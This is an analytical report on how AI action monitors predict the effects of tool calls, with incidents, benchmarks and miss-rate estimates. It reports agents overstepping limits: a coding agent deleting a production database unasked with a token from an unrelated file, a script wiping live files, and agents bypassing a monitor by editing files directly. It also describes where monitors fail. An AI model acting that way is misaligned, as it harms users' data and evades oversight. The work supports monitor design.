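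A model can have low overlap and still predict the changes that matter. For the incident update with 88 entries, a model that correctly predicted all ten modifications and none of the new records would score 10/88, or 11%. A model that wrote "0" where the database had "False" would also lose credit. Conversely, a prediction could match most of the bookkeeping and miss the one entry that removes someone's laptop. A monitor would need a score that weights changes by impact, which this benchmark doesn't provide.

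Gupta and colleagues conclude that language models guess from general knowledge instead of simulating the systems they act on. The results fit that explanation, but they don't show how much of the failure is due to the models. An experienced administrator who saw only the tool descriptions couldn't have known that a fourth asset lowers a user's clearance. Missing information and poor reasoning could both have contributed to the failures, and only the comparison with the record of changes partly separates them.

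The researchers work at Skyfall AI, which develops models for predicting how business systems change, so they have an interest in showing that general-purpose models do this badly. The models they tested all date from 2025. Today's models are considerably stronger and may be much better at following a long record or working out how two known rules interact, but they would still need some way to learn the rules. A model trained on one installation's past changes might learn them, and an agent could discover some by trying harmless actions and observing the results.

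### The loss of PocketOS's database

Two incidents in 2026 show how documentation and local state can combine. One began on April 24 at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses to manage bookings and customers. Its founder gives a first-hand account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (Crane). A coding agent in the editor Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate setup for testing changes. It ran into a credential problem and decided, without asking, to fix it by deleting a volume (the disk space attached to a service) at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider.

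The agent searched the files for an access token and found one Crane had created for managing web addresses. It then sent Railway a request whose main part was `volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...")`. That volume held the live production database. According to Crane, the database and its backups were gone nine seconds later, and the latest backup PocketOS could still restore was three months old.

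Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* did disclose that the call "will permanently delete the volume and all its data." That section doesn't mention backups, but Railway's *Backups* lists "Wiping a volume deletes all backups" among its caveats, and already did in February. The caveat refers to wiping a volume rather than deleting one, but a careful reader would hardly expect backups to survive a deletion if they don't survive a wipe. Crane also quotes the caveat and complains that Railway had buried it. A customer had raised the danger on Railway's forum months earlier, in *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)* (tlonny). The customer often wiped test volumes and worried about wiping production by accident.

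So Railway had documented that the backups would be lost. Whether that loss counts as an undeclared side effect depends on which pages a monitor would have received. With only the page about volumes, a monitor would have had information about the loss of the data but not about the loss of the backups.

Railway's documentation also described a 48-hour window for undoing a volume deletion, which could have made the deletion look safer. In *Postgress volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026) describes deleting the wrong volume through the API on April 13, eleven days before PocketOS's loss. A Railway employee replied that the window applied only to deletions made through the dashboard and that the API deleted volumes immediately. A monitor given documentation that mentioned the window but not this limit would have underestimated the impact.

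The incident's impact depended partly on which data the volume held. Neither the identifier in the request nor any general manual could show that it was production data. Railway's API had calls for listing a project's volumes, looking up a volume in a particular environment and listing its backups, so one or two queries would probably have been enough to find out.

### What the agent had read and what remains disputed

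Crane asked the agent afterward why it had deleted the volume. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, hadn't checked whether the volume's ID was shared between environments, and hadn't read Railway's documentation on the subject. This reply is weak evidence, because a model composes such an explanation after the fact and may just be agreeing with an angry user. A session log would be better evidence, at least of whether the agent had opened the documentation.

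The agent's exact mistake is also unclear. It may have mistaken a production volume for a staging one, or it may have known that the volume existed in both environments and assumed that the API would delete only the staging copy. Railway describes a "volume instance" as a volume in a specific environment, which suggests that one volume can have several instances. The sentence about deletion doesn't specify whether all of them are deleted. Clearer documentation might have helped with the second mistake, but only looking up the volume's environment would have helped with the first.

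Crane writes that every Railway token has full access and that customers can't restrict one to an environment or a type of operation. In Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab responds that narrower tokens existed, including ones limited to a single project or environment, but concedes that the setup process didn't make the choice obvious. The Daily WTF, a site about software failures, tried creating a project token and found no option to restrict it further. The accounts are partly compatible, since a token limited to one project can still delete things within it. If the token had covered only staging, the agent's guess would have been correct.

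The other disagreement is about the backups. Crane writes that Railway stored them in the same volume as the data. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion made them look unavailable in the dashboard, and that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site. Railway recovered the database, about two days after the loss according to Mallett's *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (2026). Abdelwahab doesn't specify which copy Railway restored it from.

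The deletion was therefore less permanent than the documentation stated. A monitor still couldn't have counted on a recovery. Crane had no answer from Railway after 30 hours, and the employee who replied to antjanlaban about the earlier loss called that deletion permanent.

The same request would now have a different effect. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced on May 1 that volumes deleted through the API would stay recoverable for 48 hours, as they already did in the dashboard. A monitor that relied on an old copy of the documentation, or on news reports about PocketOS in its training data, would therefore now overestimate the impact. Railway has since published a more explicit guide to database backups, which warns that they "protect against data mistakes, not against deleting the volume itself".

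A monitor could have blocked the call without knowing any of these details. The user had asked for help in a test environment and had never mentioned deleting anything, but the call contained the word "delete" and a token from an unrelated file. That was already a strong case for stopping to ask. Better information about the volume would have shown how bad the deletion would be.

### Deletion through directory links

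In the other incident, the user did request a task that involved deletion, and the agent seems to have been wrong only about what it would delete. In September 2026, a developer posted on Reddit that Claude Code had destroyed 48,218 files of a working project in 103 seconds. The most detailed report is Antipov's *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (2026). The developer was repairing software for analyzing stock options data and had asked the agent to rebuild a test copy of the project. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the developer had told the agent to leave the original files alone.

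The existing script couldn't update the test copy in place, so the agent wrote its own script to delete the old copy first. That copy contained 614 junctions, which are Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead to another location on the disk, in this case the live project. According to the developer's analysis, the script followed the junctions and deleted the live project's files, but left the junctions in place.

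The script deleted 55,550 files, according to its log. Of these, 7,332 belonged to the old copy and the other 48,218 (87%) were live. The live files included much of the data in the project's `.git` folder, which stores the history of the project's files and might otherwise have allowed a recovery. The developer had no up-to-date copy elsewhere.

If the test copy had contained no junctions, the same script would presumably have deleted 7,332 files, as the developer wanted. The script's text doesn't show which outcome will occur. A monitor that followed Anthropic's instruction to evaluate a script as well as the command that runs it would have found code to delete a folder that the agent had good reason to delete.

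Microsoft documents what junctions are, but the effect of a deletion depends on how the command handles them. Some commands remove a junction and leave its target alone, while others follow it and delete the target's contents. Antipov doesn't name the command in the agent's script, so it is unclear whether the command's documentation mentioned this behavior or whether the agent had read it. Even perfect documentation would only have supported the prediction that the deletion would reach the targets of any junctions in the folder. Someone would still have had to check the folder for junctions, which a short read-only command can do.

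The evidence for this incident is thinner than for PocketOS. It comes from one developer's post, which is no longer on Reddit, and Antipov notes that nobody has independently confirmed the number of lost files. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* and InternetUA both cite TechRadar, whose *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* relies on the same post. Antipov doesn't report whether a monitor reviewed the script before it ran. He says that Claude Code's built-in sandbox works on Windows only if the user has installed WSL2, a system for running Linux inside Windows.

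The mechanism is plausible whatever the exact count, and local documentation could have helped. Claude Code's monitor receives the project's CLAUDE.md file, which could have included a sentence such as "The test copy contains links to live files". Unlike the number of assets a user has today, the links were probably a stable part of the setup. But someone would have had to recognize the danger before the deletion. According to InternetUA, this was the last of eleven repair tasks, and the first ten had gone without trouble.

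## Misuse of interfaces whose rules are documented

Callers can miss or misapply a rule even when the documentation states it correctly. An API misuse is a call that breaks one of the API's usage rules, which are conditions on how programs call it. A rule might require a program to check that a file exists before opening it, or forbid a certain input value. Some misuses cause an immediate error, but those that run normally and do something the caller didn't intend can mislead a monitor about an action's impact.

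### Absent, missed and misapplied rules

Sometimes the documentation doesn't state the rule at all. This Java code prepares to encrypt a message in CBC mode, which splits the message into blocks and mixes a starting value into the first one:

```java
byte[] start = new byte[16];   // sixteen zeros, every time
cipher.init(Cipher.ENCRYPT_MODE, key, new IvParameterSpec(start));
```

The starting value in CBC encryption should be random. If it never changes, identical messages produce identical encrypted text, so an eavesdropper can tell when someone sends the same message twice. Egele, Brumley and colleagues (2013) point out in *An Empirical Study of Cryptographic Misuse in Android Applications* that the documentation for CBC didn't mention this rule.

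In other cases the documentation states the rule, but the caller misses it. The next example opens an encrypted connection and sends a customer's card details:

```java
SSLSocketFactory factory = (SSLSocketFactory) SSLSocketFactory.getDefault();
Socket socket = factory.createSocket("pay.example.com", 443);
socket.getOutputStream().write(cardDetails);
```

A server proves its identity with a certificate, a file in which a trusted authority vouches for the server's name. Java checked that the certificate was genuine but left the program to check that the name on it was `pay.example.com`. If the program did not, an attacker who intercepted the connection could present a genuine certificate for another site and read the card details. Georgiev, Iyengar and colleagues (2012), in *The Most Dangerous Code in the World*, found no explanation of the program's responsibility in the API documentation,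 only a warning deep inside a separate reference guide.

A caller can also know about a rule and apply it wrongly. Amazon's payment library for the language PHP contained this line, which sets an option in cURL, a popular library for transferring data:

```php
curl_setopt($curlHandle, CURLOPT_SSL_VERIFYHOST, true);
```

According to cURL's manual, setting `CURLOPT_SSL_VERIFYHOST` to 2 makes cURL check that the name on the certificate matches the server, while 1 only makes it check that the certificate contains a name. PHP converts `true` to 1, so a line that sets the option to `true` seems to turn the matching check on but turns it off. The default was already 2, so the library would have been safer without the line.

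A finished program shows that someone broke a rule but not what that person had read. Amazon's developer may have misunderstood the manual or never opened it. Experiments with language models can better distinguish these possibilities because the researchers control what documentation the model receives.

### Evidence from programmers

Java programmers often break a well-documented rule about iterators, which step through a collection one element at a time. If a program changes the collection and then keeps using the iterator, Java raises a `ConcurrentModificationException`. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Static API-Misuse Detectors*, Amann, Nguyen and colleagues (2017) reviewed the top 5% of 2,854 Stack Overflow threads about this exception and found that 57% of those asked how to fix that misuse. This shows that many people remain confused despite thorough documentation, although the percentage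 isn't a misuse rate, since people who follow the rule have nothing to ask about.

Amann and colleagues also assembled a collection of 100 misuses of Java APIs. They took 73 from bug reports in 21 projects and 17 from a survey of developers, and wrote the other ten to illustrate rules from earlier studies. In 48 of the misuses, the program lacked a necessary condition, such as a check that a value wasn't empty. In 30 it lacked a required call, and in ten it didn't handle an error that it should have. (Some misuses had several faults.)

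The researchers used part of this collection to test four detectors that infer the rules from code. Each looks for frequent patterns and reports calls that deviate from them. The researchers checked up to 20 of each detector's top-ranked reports in each of five projects. Only 17 of the 230 reports were correct, and the best detector's precision was 11.4%. In a separate test on 53 known misuses in real projects, the best detector found 11. The most common cause of false alarms was unusual but correct code.

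A language model might make the same mistake if it judges a call by its resemblance to code in its training data. It could flag a safe call because it is rare and approve a dangerous one because it is common. The second error is plausible in cryptography, where most programmers seem to break the rules.

Egele and colleagues examined Android apps downloaded from Google's app store in 2012. Their program, CryptoLint, traces the inputs of each encryption call back to their origin and can detect, for example, whether a key is written into the app's code. Of the 11,748 apps it successfully analyzed, 10,327 (88%) broke at least one of six rules.

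| Rule | Apps that broke it | Share of all apps |
|---|---|---|
| Don't encrypt in ECB mode | 7,656 | 65% |
| Don't use a constant encryption key | 3,644 | 31% |
| Don't use a constant starting value in CBC mode | 1,932 | 16% |
| Use at least 1,000 rounds to turn a password into a key | 1,636 | 14% |
| Don't start the secure random number generator from a constant | 1,629 | 14% |
| Don't use a constant salt (extra data mixed into a password) | 1,574 | 13% |

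ECB mode encrypts every block separately, so repeated blocks in a message are still visible as repeats in the encrypted output. In 5,656 of the apps, the programmer named only an encryption method, such as AES or DES, and the library defaulted to ECB. A monitor that summarized such a call as "encrypts the data with AES" would be correct but would miss the problem, because AES itself is sound and the weakness comes from ECB.

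The random number generator was the only API in the study whose documentation had a useful discussion of security. Almost as many apps broke its rule as broke the undocumented rule about CBC. The study doesn't report how many apps used each feature, so the misuse rates could be very different, and these counts can't show whether the documentation helped. Of the 1,629 apps that misused the generator, 1,588 also broke the rule about ECB and no others. This overlap suggests that many of the programmers copied the same code and never saw the discussion of security.

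The 88% is a count of broken rules, not of apps that an attacker could exploit. *To Fix or Not to Fix* (Wickert, Baumgärtner and colleagues, 2022) notes that earlier studies of this kind hadn't closely examined whether their findings were valid or severe. Google's library for checking app licenses, for instance, used a constant starting value, but only to obscure a record on the phone.

The certificate study has stronger evidence of harm because Georgiev and colleagues tried the attack. They redirected programs' connections to their own server, which presented three kinds of certificate that a program should reject, including a genuine certificate for a different site. Amazon's and PayPal's payment libraries, Chase's mobile banking app and several widely used Java libraries each accepted at least one of them. Georgiev and colleagues did not estimate how common such failures are, but a single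 faulty library can expose every program built on it.

Georgiev and colleagues mostly blame the interfaces. cURL has two options with similar names, VERIFYPEER and VERIFYHOST. The first takes true or false, while the second takes a number but accepts `true` without an error. PayPal's library originally turned both checks off. In April 2012 PayPal tried to fix this by setting both options to `true`, but the name check was still broken. The researchers call the interface "almost perversely bad". In a mailing list post that borrows the study's title, *The Most Dangerous Code in the World* (Stenberg, 2012), cURL's maintainer took this remark to be about a single option with three possible values. That may be fair to cURL as a whole, but one such option broke the payment code of two large companies.

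Clearer warnings might not have prevented all of these failures. The front page for Python's `urllib` module had a bright pink box warning that it didn't check certificates, yet even programs with high security needs routinely used it. Some developers may have read the warning and accepted the risk. Georgiev and colleagues also found developers who had deliberately turned off certificate checks.

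### Misuse by language models

Language models learn to program partly from code that contains these mistakes. *Can LLM Replace Stack Overflow?* (Zhong and Wang, 2023) introduced RobustAPI, an early test for such mistakes that uses 1,208 programming questions from Stack Overflow about 18 Java APIs. A checker compares the order of calls and the error handling in each answer with 41 rules that the APIs' documentation supports. GPT-4 broke a rule in 62% of its answers. The questions were harder than average because Zhong and Wang kept only those that had a human answer on the site containing a misuse. Many of the violations were mild, such as failing to handle an error when writing to a file.

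Zhuo, He and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Mitigating API Misuse in Large Language Models*, labeled 6,701 misuses that GitHub Copilot and two small open models made while completing real code. They distinguish four types: choosing a real function that does the wrong job, inventing a function or parameter, leaving out something required, and adding something unnecessary. *An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code* (2026) describes a similar mixture, with models both repeating familiar human mistakes and inventing parts of the API.

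Calling a real function that does the wrong job is more dangerous than calling one that doesn't exist, because a call to a nonexistent function usually fails. An invented parameter can also be dangerous if the service ignores parameters it doesn't recognize. Suppose an agent calls `delete_folder(path="/projects/2023", keep_backup=true)`, but there is no `keep_backup` option. If the storage service ignores the parameter, it deletes the folder and keeps no backup. A monitor that relies on the parameter's name would predict a much milder result.

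### Experiments that varied the documentation

Several experiments have tested whether models misuse APIs because they lack information by changing the documentation the models read. Better documentation generally reduced errors, sometimes by a lot, but many remained.

Zhong and Wang found that GPT-3.5 broke a rule in 63% of the answers that compiled. When the prompt included the relevant rules, it broke one in 65%. A single correct example of the same API reduced the figure to 39%, so the model could evidently write better code than it did when given only the rules.

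In *From Retrieved Evidence to Security Outcomes*, Lu, Spero and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment with GPT-5.5 and an older open model, Llama 3.3 70B. The models wrote short Java programs for 12 security tasks, such as storing a key or verifying a server's name. The researchers varied the material that accompanied each task and collected 23,760 programs. If a program compiled and used the required API, they checked it for 13 kinds of misuse, both by hand and with an automatic detector.

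| Material added to the task | Programs with a misuse, GPT-5.5 | Programs with a misuse, Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.6% | 58.5% |
| An instruction to write secure code | 17.7% | 53.3% |
| API documentation | 23.1% | 45.7% |
| Official developer guides | 14.0% | 39.4% |
| Code examples | 10.5% | 21.4% |
| Descriptions of known misuses | 0% | 29.5% |

Telling GPT-5.5 to write secure code worked about as well as giving it the API documentation. The instruction included no specific rules, so the model must already have learned many of the rules it had been breaking. Missing knowledge was therefore only part of the problem. Llama barely improved with the instruction, perhaps because it had learned fewer of the rules.

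GPT-5.5 got a perfect score in the last row, but the descriptions came from the same list of misuses that the researchers checked for. The score shows that the model can avoid a mistake when the text names it, but not that it would avoid mistakes missing from the list. The order of the other rows is uncertain because there were only 12 tasks. The researchers also ran GPT-5.5 with reasoning turned off and didn't let either model test its code, so a current coding agent would probably do better.

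The 23.1% in the documentation row also has more than one cause. A search program chose five passages for each task, and it may have missed the relevant one. In other cases, the documentation may not have stated the rule, or the model may have received the rule but not followed it.

In *Learning from Execution*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave three models the documentation for every function that a task required, so the models did not have to search for it. On tasks with ndonnx, a little-known Python library for numerical work, the strongest model's success rate rose from 35% to 56%, and the weakest model's from 12% to 45%. On a second set of tasks, where the models could rely more on general knowledge, success rates rose by at most about four percentage points, and no model reached 60% on either set.

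Some of the remaining failures had little to do with documentation. In one task, the model had to scale each row of a table to a given average. It had the correct entry for `sum`, but it used each row's sum as its average. In another task, a model tried to get an array's length with `len(x)`, which ndonnx doesn't support. The entry for arrays, as the paper quotes it, gave only a signature and didn't rule this out, so even this "complete" documentation had gaps.

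Models can also follow an older version of an interface that they learned in training, even when told it has changed. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on writing code for 270 functions that had changed or appeared since 2023. When the models were given only a short note about the change, about 75% of the programs adopted it at least in part, and 43% of those ran. Adding the full documentation raised the share that ran to 66%. Asking the models to reason first or review their own code raised it by about 11 points. Of the programs that didn't adopt the change, 16% still used the old function despite the note. The models were small or old, and a program that runs can still misuse a function. But a monitor could make a similar mistake with an interface such as Railway's deletion call, judging it by its old behavior even when given the current documentation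 page.

The strongest evidence that documentation helps comes from unfamiliar software. *When LLMs Meet API Documentation* (2025) tested four less common Python libraries and found that retrieved documentation improved models' correct use of them by 83% to 220%. This fits the large gains with ndonnx. A company's internal tools are unfamiliar to every model, so documenting them well is probably worth the effort.

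Better documentation can't prevent every wrong call, as the newest experiment shows. *GoldiBench* (2026) gives agents the right editing tools and tests whether they can choose how strongly to apply each one to turn a starting image into a target image. Access to the application's manual didn't change any model's success rate, but measurements of the difference between the two images raised GPT-6.1's rate from 17% to 47% and Opus 5.5's from 13% to 34%. Choosing input values is part of making a correct call, although a wrong amount here isn't API misuse in the strict sense, since no usage rule gives the right one. The right values often depend on the data rather than on anything a manual could contain.

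### Judging a misused call

When an agent misuses an interface, its call does something other than what the agent intended. Let I be the set of effects the agent intends, and let D and A again be the stated and actual effects. Even if the documentation is perfect, so that D = A, I can differ from both when the agent misuses the interface.

Suppose the user asks the agent to delete file versions more than 30 days old, and the agent proposes this call:

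```
delete_versions(path="/projects", older_than=30)
```

The tool's description correctly states that `older_than` is a number of hours, so the call would delete every version more than 30 hours old, including nearly all of the month that the user wanted to keep. A monitor that reads the call as the agent intended it will match the 30 to the user's request and approve. It has predicted I, although the description it was given would have led it to A.

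The agent's explanation could make this error more likely. In Codex, the monitor receives the agent's justification, which might be "removes versions older than 30 days". Claude Code's monitor doesn't receive the agent's prose, which should help, but it still needs the user's request, which also mentions 30 days. The monitor may also misread the unit for the same reason the agent did, especially if the two models are similar.

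The closest experiment to a monitor's task is about finding misuses rather than avoiding them. Galappaththi, Ribeiro and Nadi (2025), in *Detecting and Fixing API Misuses of Data Science Libraries*, gave models 38 short Python programs with a misuse and 38 corrected versions. One of the misuses involves a function that fills empty cells in a table with the average of their column:

```python
imputer = SimpleImputer(missing_values=np.nan, strategy="mean")
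filled = imputer.fit_transform(df)
print(filled[:, 1])   # the second column
```

According to the documentation, this setting discards any column with no values. If the table has two columns and the second is empty, the last line fails. If the table also has a third column with some values, the line prints that column instead and raises no error. The code is correct when the table is full. A model needs both the rule and information about the data to judge the code.

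Galappaththi and colleagues gave models the relevant documentation and information about the data where they could, although the documentation had an explicit rule for only 18 of the 38 misuses. The best F1 score was 61%, but it fell to 49% when models had to look up the documentation and inspect the data themselves. The researchers counted a detection only if the model also explained the problem correctly. This is a sensible standard for a monitor, since a block for the wrong reason won't help the agent find a safer call. The test was small and current models would probably score higher, but the drop suggests that giving a model the relevant passage helps more than giving it access to the full documentation.

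Even when a model checks documented rules, it may not act on what it finds. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026) tests agents that have to follow a long document of standing rules, much as a monitor follows a written policy. Agents frequently carried out a check that a rule required and then acted against its result. The best model was 14 points ahead of the leading models of June 2026 but still failed 63.8% of the tasks.

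The benchmark paper recommends turning policies into ordinary software that checks tool calls outside the model. This works for rules that depend only on the form of a call. Such a check could have rejected `true` as a value for VERIFYHOST, because the option takes a number. But it would accept `older_than=30`, because 30 is a valid number of hours.

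## How a gap in documentation becomes a wrong risk judgment

A monitor can understand a description perfectly and still approve a harmful action if the description leaves out the harm. For example, if a user asks an agent to delete `/projects/2023`, a monitor that doesn't know about the mirroring rule will probably approve the call, and the company will lose its backup.

The general argument has four premises and a conclusion:

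1. A monitor predicts an action's effects mainly from text.
2. Some actions have harmful effects that the text doesn't mention.
3. The monitor's other knowledge doesn't always supply those effects.
4. A monitor that predicts no serious harm usually approves the action.
5. Therefore, a monitor will approve some harmful actions.

No published experiment seems to test this whole chain. To do so, a researcher would have to show one monitor the same harmful calls with complete, incomplete and false descriptions, then compare its verdicts. Existing experiments change other parts of the monitor's input, so the evidence for each premise is mostly indirect.

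### How much monitors depend on text

Monitors in current products receive mostly text, often shortened. *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) tests judges of tool calls on the last few steps of a session, with each tool result cut to 1,000 characters, because that is what a judge sees in practice. OpenAI's software kit for building agents, for example, includes a function that cuts older tool results longer than 500 characters. If an agent had listed the company's storage rules an hour earlier, the line about mirroring could be gone by the time the monitor reviewed the deletion.

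Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *ToolRosetta*, tested whether monitors respond to an action or to its wording. They rewrote 1,938 proposed actions from two collections, each as a line of Python and as a shell command, without changing what the action would do. Gemini 3.8 Flash changed none of its verdicts in the larger collection, and no leading model's error rates moved by more than 3.4 percentage points. But four of the five small models trained specifically as monitors blocked more of the harmless actions in that collection when the actions were written as shell commands, with increases of 21 to 47 percentage points. For TS-Guard, Mou and colleagues' monitor, the rate rose from 8% to 29%.

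Those four models were reacting to wording, since the effects hadn't changed. The stronger models mostly weren't, but they may still have relied only on text, because every version contained the same tool name, input values and history, and the test didn't change the tools' descriptions.

Hasan and colleagues tested fuller tool descriptions on agents rather than monitors. *97% of MCP Tool Descriptions Are Broken* (Tiwari, 2026) reports that the median gain in success rate was 5.85 percentage points. The effect on a monitor could be quite different, because an agent mainly needs to know which tool does the job, while a monitor needs to know what else the tool does.

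Not every monitor needs a description of the agent's actions. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues built one that learns from recorded runs how often each state leads to an unsafe one. With household agents, it reduced unsafe behavior by 65% while the agents still completed about 80% as many tasks as before. However, experts have to define the unsafe states, and someone has to collect enough recorded runs. That seems feasible for household hazards such as a stove left on, but harder for a company whose employees add new rules every week.

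### Whether the missing effects do harm

Most undeclared side effects are probably trivial, like the weather tool's record of which city someone looked up.

Some documentation gaps are serious. Shi and colleagues inspected real tools by hand and describe five kinds of consequence: failed tasks, unexpected operations, hidden load on the system, exposed private data and openings for attackers. One tool is described as just repeating a message, but its reply also includes the server's secret key. Another is described as running database queries "safely" on a table of salaries, but it runs any command it receives and saves the changes. A monitor that relied on this description might not closely check a command that deletes records.

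Li and colleagues found an undocumented function in one software kit that can stop any process on the computer and everything it has started. They also found a server that was documented as having read-only access to GitHub, but its code could change users' details. They compared the code with README files, so the text a monitor receives may be more complete than those files.

Both groups read code and descriptions without running monitors on these tools, so their cases show what could go wrong but not how often it does.

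The rate among tools gives a rough idea of how many agents are exposed. Shi and colleagues' data implies that about 2.8% of described tools have an undeclared side effect as their main fault. If an agent has 20 tools and each one is drawn independently, the chance of at least one affected tool is:

1 − (1 − 0.028)²⁰ ≈ 0.43

Real agents don't get their tools this way. The servers in the data have about nine tools each on average, so an agent with 20 tools may have taken them all from two or three servers. The faults are also concentrated in a small share of the servers. The expected number of affected tools is still 20 × 0.028 = 0.56, but an agent that has one is more likely to have several, which means that fewer agents have any:

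chance of at least one = expected number / average number among agents that have any

If agents with any affected tools had three on average, the chance would be 0.56 / 3, or about 19%. Three is only an illustration, because Shi and colleagues report clustering for all inconsistencies together, not for side effects alone.

Both figures include trivial effects. If one in ten of the hidden side effects were serious, the 43% would fall to about 5%. An agent may also never call the affected tool. But a company running hundreds of agents may still have a fair number that could cause a serious, undocumented effect with a single tool call.

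### What a model can infer without documentation

Poor documentation may hardly matter for common commands, because language models learn a great deal about them in training. A monitor doesn't need a manual page to predict that `git push --force` can overwrite colleagues' work. Training helps much less with a company's internal tools, or with effects that come from local state, such as the hidden workflows that Gupta and colleagues' models failed to predict.

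No amount of training lets a monitor distinguish two situations in which it receives exactly the same input. Suppose agents at two companies propose the same deletion, with the same request and the same description, and only one of the companies has a mirroring rule. The monitor blocks the call with some probability b, which has to be the same in both cases. Its chance of missing the harmful deletion is 1 − b, and its chance of blocking the harmless one is b, so:

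misses + false blocks = (1 − b) + b = 1

A model that knows how common such rules are can choose a more sensible b, but it can't make the sum any smaller.

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, proves more generally that for any given information and tolerated miss rate, there is a lowest rate of false blocks that any rule or combination of monitors using only that information can achieve. More information can lower this limit, although it doesn't always.

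One of Ray's experiments shows that having the right information isn't enough either. It uses 123 pairs of tool calls with identical actions and instructions. In each pair, one instruction came from the user and the other from an untrusted tool result. Without knowing the source of the instructions, no monitor could identify the unauthorized call more than half the time. When given the source, a very small model still did no better than chance, a model with 3 billion parameters ranked the unauthorized call as riskier in 56% of pairs, and one with 7 billion did so in 97%.

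### From a missing fact to an approval

When a monitor lacks a fact, its decision seems to depend on its default. *ScopeJudge* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 4,897 tool calls made by security-testing agents, and 7.7% of those calls went beyond what the client had allowed. The client's limits were in the user's request. When the models received only a general policy and the proposed call, without that request, they approved almost all of the violations because nothing in their input looked wrong.

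Anthropic got the opposite result when it tried hiding the user's messages from Claude Code's monitor. This version missed fewer harmful actions than any other, but it blocked actions that users had clearly asked for. Anthropic instructs the monitor to treat anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorized until the user says otherwise, so without the user's messages almost nothing is authorized.

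These experiments removed information about permission, and a monitor may respond differently when it lacks information about an action's effects. A monitor can fairly easily follow an instruction to assume that the user hasn't agreed, because it can look for the user's agreement. It has nothing definite to look for when it is told to assume harms that the documentation doesn't mention.

A monitor can also block a harmful action without predicting the harm. For example, one could have stopped the agent at PocketOS because it used a token it had found in an unrelated file. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor recognized the danger but allowed the action because it wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who says "Clean up the PR" (a proposed change to a project's code), for instance, hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Better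 documentation of effects wouldn't have prevented these misses.

This is evidence against blaming documentation for most of a monitor's errors, at least for coding agents. But it comes from a test of 52 actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterward. The test couldn't include harm that nobody noticed, and people are most likely to overlook undeclared harm.

### A simple model of the miss rate

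A short formula shows how much undeclared harm could matter. Let u be the share of harmful actions whose harm is undeclared. Let r be the chance that the monitor stops such an action anyway, usually because it infers the harm from other knowledge. Let m be the monitor's miss rate when the text does declare the harm. Then:

total miss rate = u(1 − r) + (1 − u)m

Take u = 20%, r = 50% and m = 5%. These values are illustrative and don't come from any measurement. They give:

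0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.10 + 0.04 = 0.14

This monitor misses 14% of harmful actions. Even if it never made a mistake about a declared harm (m = 0), it would still miss 10%. The next table keeps r and m the same and varies u.

| Share of harmful actions with undeclared harm (u) | Misses from undeclared harm | Misses from declared harm | Total miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8% | 1.4% | 4.9% | 6.3% |
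| 10% | 5% | 4.5% | 9.5% |
| 20% | 10% | 4% | 14% |
| 50% | 25% | 2.5% | 27.5% |

At these values of r and m, undeclared harm causes most of the misses when u is above about 9%. Below that, a developer would gain more from improving the monitor's reading and reasoning than from gathering more evidence about effects.

The 2.8% is a share of tools, most of which probably never do any harm, whereas u is a share of harmful actions. The two could differ a lot in either direction, so we can't assume the first row is the realistic one.

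Agents avoid harms they have read about, which is one reason u might be higher. Suppose that, without any caution, an agent would propose 100 actions with declared harm and three with undeclared harm. Undeclared harm would then account for about 3% of the harmful actions. If the agent recognizes and avoids 90% of the declared harms, it proposes ten actions with declared harm but still all three with undeclared harm, and u rises to 3/13, or 23%. A more careful agent therefore leaves the monitor with fewer harmful actions, but a larger share of them are hard to detect. The 2.8% also excludes effects that come from a company's own rules.

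On the other hand, the worst actions are often obviously destructive. In two of Anthropic's internal incidents, one agent deleted remote branches and another tried to change the structure of a production database. The danger was clear from the command in both cases. If most harmful actions are like these, u could be close to zero.

Nobody appears to have measured u or r. Researchers could estimate u from a collection of incidents by checking whether the text available before each action stated the harm. They could estimate r by giving a monitor harmful calls with the sentence about the harm removed.

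### Published error rates

Several groups have published error rates for monitors in deployed products, but their tests differ so much that the rates are hard to compare. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the only independent test in the table, and the companies ran the others themselves.

| Product | Test | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
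| Claude Code | 52 real actions that went beyond the user's wishes, and 10,000 ordinary ones | 17% | 0.4% |
| Claude Code | 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% | Not tested |
| Claude Code, August 2026 | A dangerous command in each of 1,053 coding sessions | 11% | Not reported |
| Claude Code, Ji and colleagues | 160 actions in deliberately ambiguous tasks | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| Codex | Synthetic actions that went beyond the user's wishes, and real requests | 9.7% | At most 0.9% |

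Ji and colleagues wrote tasks in which the user's goal was clear but the exact target, the extent of the possible damage or the level of risk was not. These tasks are a much harder test than ordinary traffic, so their 70.3% miss rate doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%. That figure leaves out file edits inside the project, which Claude Code approves without consulting the monitor. Such edits made up 37% of the actions that changed anything, and counting them raised the miss rate to 81%. In cleanup tasks, for example, agents that couldn't find the usual command edited the underlying files directly, which bypassed the monitor.

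The figure for Codex comes from Trębacz and colleagues. The monitor approved 99.1% of real requests and denied the other 0.9%. Some of those denials were presumably right, so it wrongly blocked at most 0.9%.

The same model's miss rate can vary widely between tests. In Demirkiran and Ernstberger's data, Gemini 3.8 Flash missed 2% of the unsafe actions in one collection and 17% in the other.

None of these tests separates declared harm from undeclared harm, so none of the rates can serve as m. The rates don't give a reliable total for the model either, because u is near zero in a test built from recognizable dangers. A monitor could score very well on all of these tests and still miss most undeclared harm.

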